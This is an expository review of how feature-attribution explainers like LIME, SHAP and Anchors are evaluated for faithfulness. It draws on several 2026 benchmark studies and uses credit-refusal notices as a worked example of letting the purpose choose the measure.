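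Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also disagree in this way with a third test, infidelity. Infidelity is the expected squared difference between the change in the model's output that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs. It also depends on how the tester changes the input. If the tester removes one fault at a time from the applicant's form, leave-one-out has no error and SHAP has an average squared error of 0.008. If the tester removes all three at once, SHAP correctly predicts a fall of 0.8, while leave-one-out predicts a fall of 0.6, for a squared error of 0.04.

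### Inputs the model has never seen

As the indigo bunting example showed, a removal test can give a misleading score when the model's output changes because the altered input is unusual.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared deleting words with replacing them with a placeholder symbol absent from the models' original training. The black boxes were small language models that choose between fixed options and return a probability for each. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 with deletion to 0.584 with the placeholder, while the score of a random ranking rose from 0.195 to 0.297. KernelSHAP's lead over random therefore fell from 0.463 to 0.287. Replacing arbitrary words did more damage than deleting them, which suggests that the model was partly reacting to the placeholder.

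Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Explain the prediction for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
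4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on images that lost the same share of pixels at random.

The new network was trained on images with gaps of this kind, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. Several widely used gradient-based explainers did no better than a random choice of pixels, which suggests that a convincing appearance is poor evidence of a good explanation. The test did not include LIME, KernelSHAP or Anchors, so it provides no direct evidence about them. Including LIME would have taken a very long time, about 19 years for a million images at the ten minutes per image that Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016.

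Retraining also affects what ROAR measures, because the new model may rely on features that the original one ignored. For example, if the bank model that uses only missed payments were retrained without them, it could use overdrafts instead and lose only some of its accuracy. ROAR therefore measures how much information the removed features add to the rest of the data, which can differ from how much the original model used them.

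### A shared test bench

*OpenXAI* (2022), by Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues, presents a software package meant to make comparisons easier to repeat. The package includes datasets, trained models, explainers such as LIME and SHAP, measures of faithfulness, stability and fairness, and public leaderboards. Researchers can test a new explainer on the same models and inputs as everyone else, which removes two of the choices that can bias a comparison.

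Two of its measures change features without removing them. One tests whether perturbing the highest-ranked features changes the prediction a lot, and the other tests whether perturbing the remaining features hardly changes it. Small changes keep the inputs more like the data the model was trained on, but they can miss a feature that affects the prediction only after a large change.

A leaderboard's rankings still depend on its definitions. OpenXAI treats the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation, which favours explainers that return slopes. The 2026 comparisons of LIME and SHAP described below each assembled their own data, models and measures rather than relying on OpenXAI.

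### Four comparisons from 2026

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* compared LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out as explainers of logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on 32 classification datasets. One of its two faithfulness measures correlates the feature weights with the changes in the prediction when features are perturbed.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two regression datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality. They kept the models with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine quality. They then shifted each feature by the same amount and checked whether the features with the largest weights changed the output most. Random weights scored about zero on this check.

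*XAI-ARENA* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4, a large language model from OpenAI, to rate explanations on a scale of 1 to 7. GPT-5.4 played four roles, ranging from a machine learning developer to an end user with no technical background. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME, a counterfactual explainer and two methods that describe a whole model.

Delaunay's audit ranked the words in 100 texts using leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP that explains the log odds, and a random ranking. The last two rows below come from the task of comparing two sentences.

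| Data | Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tabular datasets | Correlation of weights with output changes (higher is better) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 |
| House prices | Rank correlation with output changes (higher is better) | 0.711 | 0.626 |
| Wine quality | Rank correlation with output changes (higher is better) | 0.313 | 0.290 |
| XAI-Arena | Faithfulness as rated by GPT-5.4 | Lowest of five | Highest of five |
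| Text | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Text | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.260 |

The first row gives the lowest and highest averages across groups of models with similar accuracy, for inputs that every model classified correctly. The paper reverses the sign of these scores so that lower is better on all its measures. The table uses the usual sign.

### How the measure changes the winner

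Spieker and colleagues' measure favors explainers that find slopes. In the earlier linear model, which adds three points for each year in a job and one for each year of credit history, the coefficients would score 1 on this test, while the exact Shapley values for the example applicant would score −1. LIME's small lead over SHAP is therefore weak evidence that LIME is more faithful in general. Both methods scored far above zero, so both did better than chance.

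Leave-one-out does well on the tabular benchmark, with average scores between 0.81 and 0.94 on the inputs that every model classified correctly. The researchers suspect that this is because the explainer and the measure perturb features in a similar way. For the refused applicant above, leave-one-out's weights are exactly the changes caused by removing one fault at a time, so they would get a correlation of 1, while the exact Shapley values would get 0.72.

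The benchmark also scored the same explanations by selectivity, which is measured by removing features in order of importance, much like a deletion curve. The three explainers' average scores were within about 0.04 of each other in every accuracy group. On the correctly classified inputs, LIME did slightly better than KernelSHAP in eight of the ten groups. Judged by selectivity alone, the choice between the two would hardly seem to matter, although LIME would seem much less faithful than KernelSHAP if judged only by the correlation.

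Delaunay's results have a similar split. The two text tasks were comparing sentences and judging the urgency of invented emergency patients, each with two forms of question. In all four combinations, LIME had higher comprehensiveness than KernelSHAP, by at most 0.033, but KernelSHAP had better sufficiency.

Leave-one-out had the lowest comprehensiveness of the real explainers in that audit, but did best when Delaunay checked whether explanations picked out the sentences that determined a patient's urgency. For the question with three levels of urgency, 55% of leave-one-out's top words came from those sentences, compared with 50% for LIME, 48% for KernelSHAP and 33% for random words. It also agreed best with the words people highlighted in the sentence task. Agreement with people tests plausibility, though, and even the planted medical facts only show what the model should have used. It may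 have used something else.

GPT-5.4's ratings are further from a test of faithfulness. It received the explanation, the prediction, some feature values, and the names of the dataset, model type and explainer, but it could not query the black box to check the explanation. Because the explainer was named, the ratings of SHAP and LIME could also reflect what people have written about them.

The ratings for SHAP and LIME were almost uncorrelated with the results of a removal test (−0.127) but rose with stability (a correlation of 0.749 for the most strongly related measure). Fleischhauer and colleagues caution that the link with stability may partly reflect the fact that SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated. In their check against 48 people, GPT-5.4's ratings had an overall correlation of 0.693 with the participants' ratings. But the participants saw only explanations from SHAP and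 the counterfactual explainer, so the check did not test LIME's last place, 2.23 points below SHAP.

### Settings and data

The tabular benchmark ran LIME with 200 altered copies per explanation and a kernel width of 0.1. The datasets had 93 features on average, but one had 1,776, so LIME and KernelSHAP had to fit more weights than they had queries on that dataset. On ten texts, Delaunay compared each method's rankings from fewer copies with its ranking from 1,024 copies. With 128 copies, the correlation was 0.67 for KernelSHAP and 0.62 for LIME. With 512 copies, these rose to 0.84 and 0.79. Some of the low scores in the tabular benchmark may therefore be due to a small query budget.

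The narrow kernel may also explain why LIME was the most robust explainer in that benchmark despite its low faithfulness. The researchers changed each input slightly 20 times and measured how much the explanation changed. In the accuracy groups, LIME's average change on correctly classified inputs ranged from 0.12 to 0.45, and KernelSHAP's from 0.99 to 1.40. LIME also had the smallest worst-case change in every group, although leave-one-out had a smaller average change in half of them. If few copies fall inside a narrow kernel, LIME's weights may depend little on the model and so change little from one input to the next. The researchers name the kernel width as a likely cause of LIME's uneven faithfulness. A second run with a wider kernel could have tested this.

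The name SHAP also covers different algorithms. The tabular benchmark used KernelSHAP with 200 samples. XAI-Arena used specialized versions for linear models and trees, which use the model's structure, and a generic version for neural networks. LIME used 1,000 randomly altered copies of the input for every model. SHAP's better stability in XAI-Arena may come partly from its access to the model's structure.

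In Spieker and colleagues' study, scores depended more on the data than on the explainer. Moving from house prices to wine lowered LIME's score by 0.40 and SHAP's by 0.34, while the largest gap between the two explainers was under 0.09. The researchers attribute the drop to the wine data's eleven correlated chemical features. LIME nearly always ranked the same feature first for every model, whereas SHAP ranked different features first for 10% to 12% of the pairs of models. In most of those pairs, the models' sensitivity to the two features did not differ in the way SHAP's explanations implied. The study leaves open whether the models really shared a top feature or LIME missed differences between them.

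The explainers differ more clearly when features are redundant. Delaunay gave the language models hidden rules, such as treating a routine medical note as urgent if it contained either of two code words. When a model followed its rule, the explainers had to find the code words. The table shows the share of each explainer's top k words that were code words, where k is the number of code words.

| Hidden rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
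|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Any of three words | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Both of two words | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Leave-one-out fails on the either-or rules for the same reason that greedy removal failed on decision trees in LIME's first tests. LIME's kernel gives more weight to nearly complete copies, which usually still contain at least one of the code words. KernelSHAP gives nearly empty copies as much weight as nearly complete ones, and adding a single code word to a nearly empty copy changes the output. This gives KernelSHAP an advantage when evidence is redundant, which a benchmark with little redundancy would not reveal.

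### Scoring a rule as an attribution

None of the four comparisons includes Anchors. Most of their measures need feature weights, which Anchors rules don't have, so the rules would have to be converted first.

*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* combines explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors into one ranking of features, giving more weight to explainers that do well on complexity, faithfulness and stability. It converts anchors into feature scores, which are higher when less of the data falls within the rule's range. The method starts by ranking the features in each explanation, so these converted scores affect every later step.

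The rule sets no limits on a feature it doesn't mention, so all the data fall within the allowed range and the feature's score is zero. If an anchor for a model with 12 features has two conditions, the other ten features tie for last place. Computing a deletion curve would then require removing those ten in an arbitrary order, and most of the curve would depend on that order. The conversion also loses the direction of an effect and the values at which the rule applies.

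Ties cause trouble for the paper's measure of complexity as well. With R_i as the rank of feature i and d as the number of features, the measure is

(Σ 1/R_i) · log(d + 1) · (1 + 0.5 · standard deviation of the ranks)

Any ranking of d features without ties uses the numbers from 1 to d once each, so every such ranking gets the same score. For four features the score is about 5.23, whether the explanation gives nearly all its weight to one feature or spreads it evenly. An anchor whose two conditions have different scores could have the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 3, which give 4.93. If the two tied features shared a rank of 3.5 instead, the score would be 5.10. The measure would therefore depend on ties and how the software numbers them, but not on the size of the weights.

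Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need only a set of features, so they can score the features in an anchor without this conversion. For a fair comparison, LIME should supply the same number of features, since a longer list usually does better on both tests. But the tests still evaluate something different from the anchor's rule. A rule such as "income of at least 65,000" applies to everyone with that income or more, while the sufficiency test keeps only the applicant's exact income. Precision and coverage evaluate the rule itself, but they can't be computed from LIME's weights alone.

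### Why the rankings need not agree

Disagreement between explainers was a practical problem before the 2026 comparisons. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists and compared popular explainers on the same predictions. The explainers often disagreed, and practitioners commonly chose between them by habit or personal preference. The researchers proposed several measures of agreement, including the share of top features that two explanations have in common and the share that also have the same rank. These measures can give different results. For the refused applicant above, SHAP and leave-one-out have the same top two features in reverse order, so they agree fully on the first measure and not at all on the second.

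Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It concerns someone who sees only an attribution and has to infer how the model behaves near the input, for example whether a higher income would raise the probability of approval. The proof assumes that

- the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference output;
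- the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions;
- the model could be any member of a rich class, such as the functions that neural networks can represent.

Under these conditions, in some cases no way of reading the attribution does better than guessing. Suppose two models use only income, and each has an average output of 0.5 and gives an applicant a 0.7 probability of approval. SHAP assigns income +0.2 in both models. But near this applicant's income, the probability could rise with income in one model and fall in the other, and the attribution would not show which.

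The theorem covers SHAP but not LIME, whose weights need not add up to a particular total. It is also a worst-case result. SHAP's rank correlation of 0.626 on house prices shows that its values can be quite informative about ordinary models, although that test checked only the size of each effect and not its direction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. For example, a loan officer who wants to know whether more income would help an applicant can enter a higher income and see how the model's output changes.

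Shanklin and colleagues explain the conflict between faithfulness measures differently. They argue that "faithfulness" is incompletely specified. Even if everyone agrees that an explanation should accurately represent the model, a list of weights can be read in several ways, and each reading needs its own test. A reader could take the list as a prediction of how the output changes, as an order of importance, or as a set of features that are enough to produce the output.

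They support this by writing eight existing measures in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the model response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way to combine the results. Because the measures differ in these parts even when researchers calculate each one perfectly, more samples or better software would not make comprehensiveness agree with sufficiency.

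One could object that the measures share a standard of accuracy only because of how Shanklin and colleagues chose them. Each measure must compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, which excludes ROAR and would also exclude a test of whether the model's internal computation follows the explanation. Someone who thinks faithfulness is about internal computation would disagree with them about what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that other views are possible and limit their conclusion to attributions and selected features. Within that limit, their argument fits the 2026 results well.

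### Letting the purpose choose

If what an explanation claims depends on how it is used, stating its purpose can narrow the choice of measure. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of American lenders, who must send applicants a notice with the principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, those reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored. This counts against conditional Shapley values, which can assign importance to an overdraft that the model never uses.

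The notice should also help applicants see where they fell short. This is a reason to compare them with people who were approved, and it somewhat favors comprehensiveness over sufficiency. The applicant with three faults would gain more from learning about her debt than about the missed payment, because removing the debt lowers her probability of refusal most. Sufficiency would be more useful to a lender checking which single fault comes closest to causing a refusal by itself.

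Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing such notices. It groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure amounts to a faithfulness measure with its own choice of comparisons and weights. They conclude that the setting justifies some of those choices and leaves others open.

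The rules do not fully settle which reference to use. The official interpretation gives two example methods, comparing applicants with the average of all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. For example, in the earlier linear model, a refused applicant might have three years in the job and three years of credit history.

| Reference group | Average years in job | Average years of history | Points lost on job | Points lost on history |
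|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Applicants who just passed | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

Credit history is the main reason in the first comparison, and the job is the main reason in the second. Both comparisons follow the official examples, so a lender could disclose whichever reason it preferred. Researchers who choose a purpose after seeing their results could likewise pick the result they prefer, so they should state the purpose and the measure that follows from it before they run the comparison.

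When the purpose doesn't settle a choice, researchers can at least report what they chose, as Sarpong and Commey ask in their July 2026 checklist. Some of the 2026 papers report much of this information, so readers can tell that the tabular benchmark and XAI-Arena ran different versions of SHAP. But a paper could report every item on the checklist without tuning LIME.
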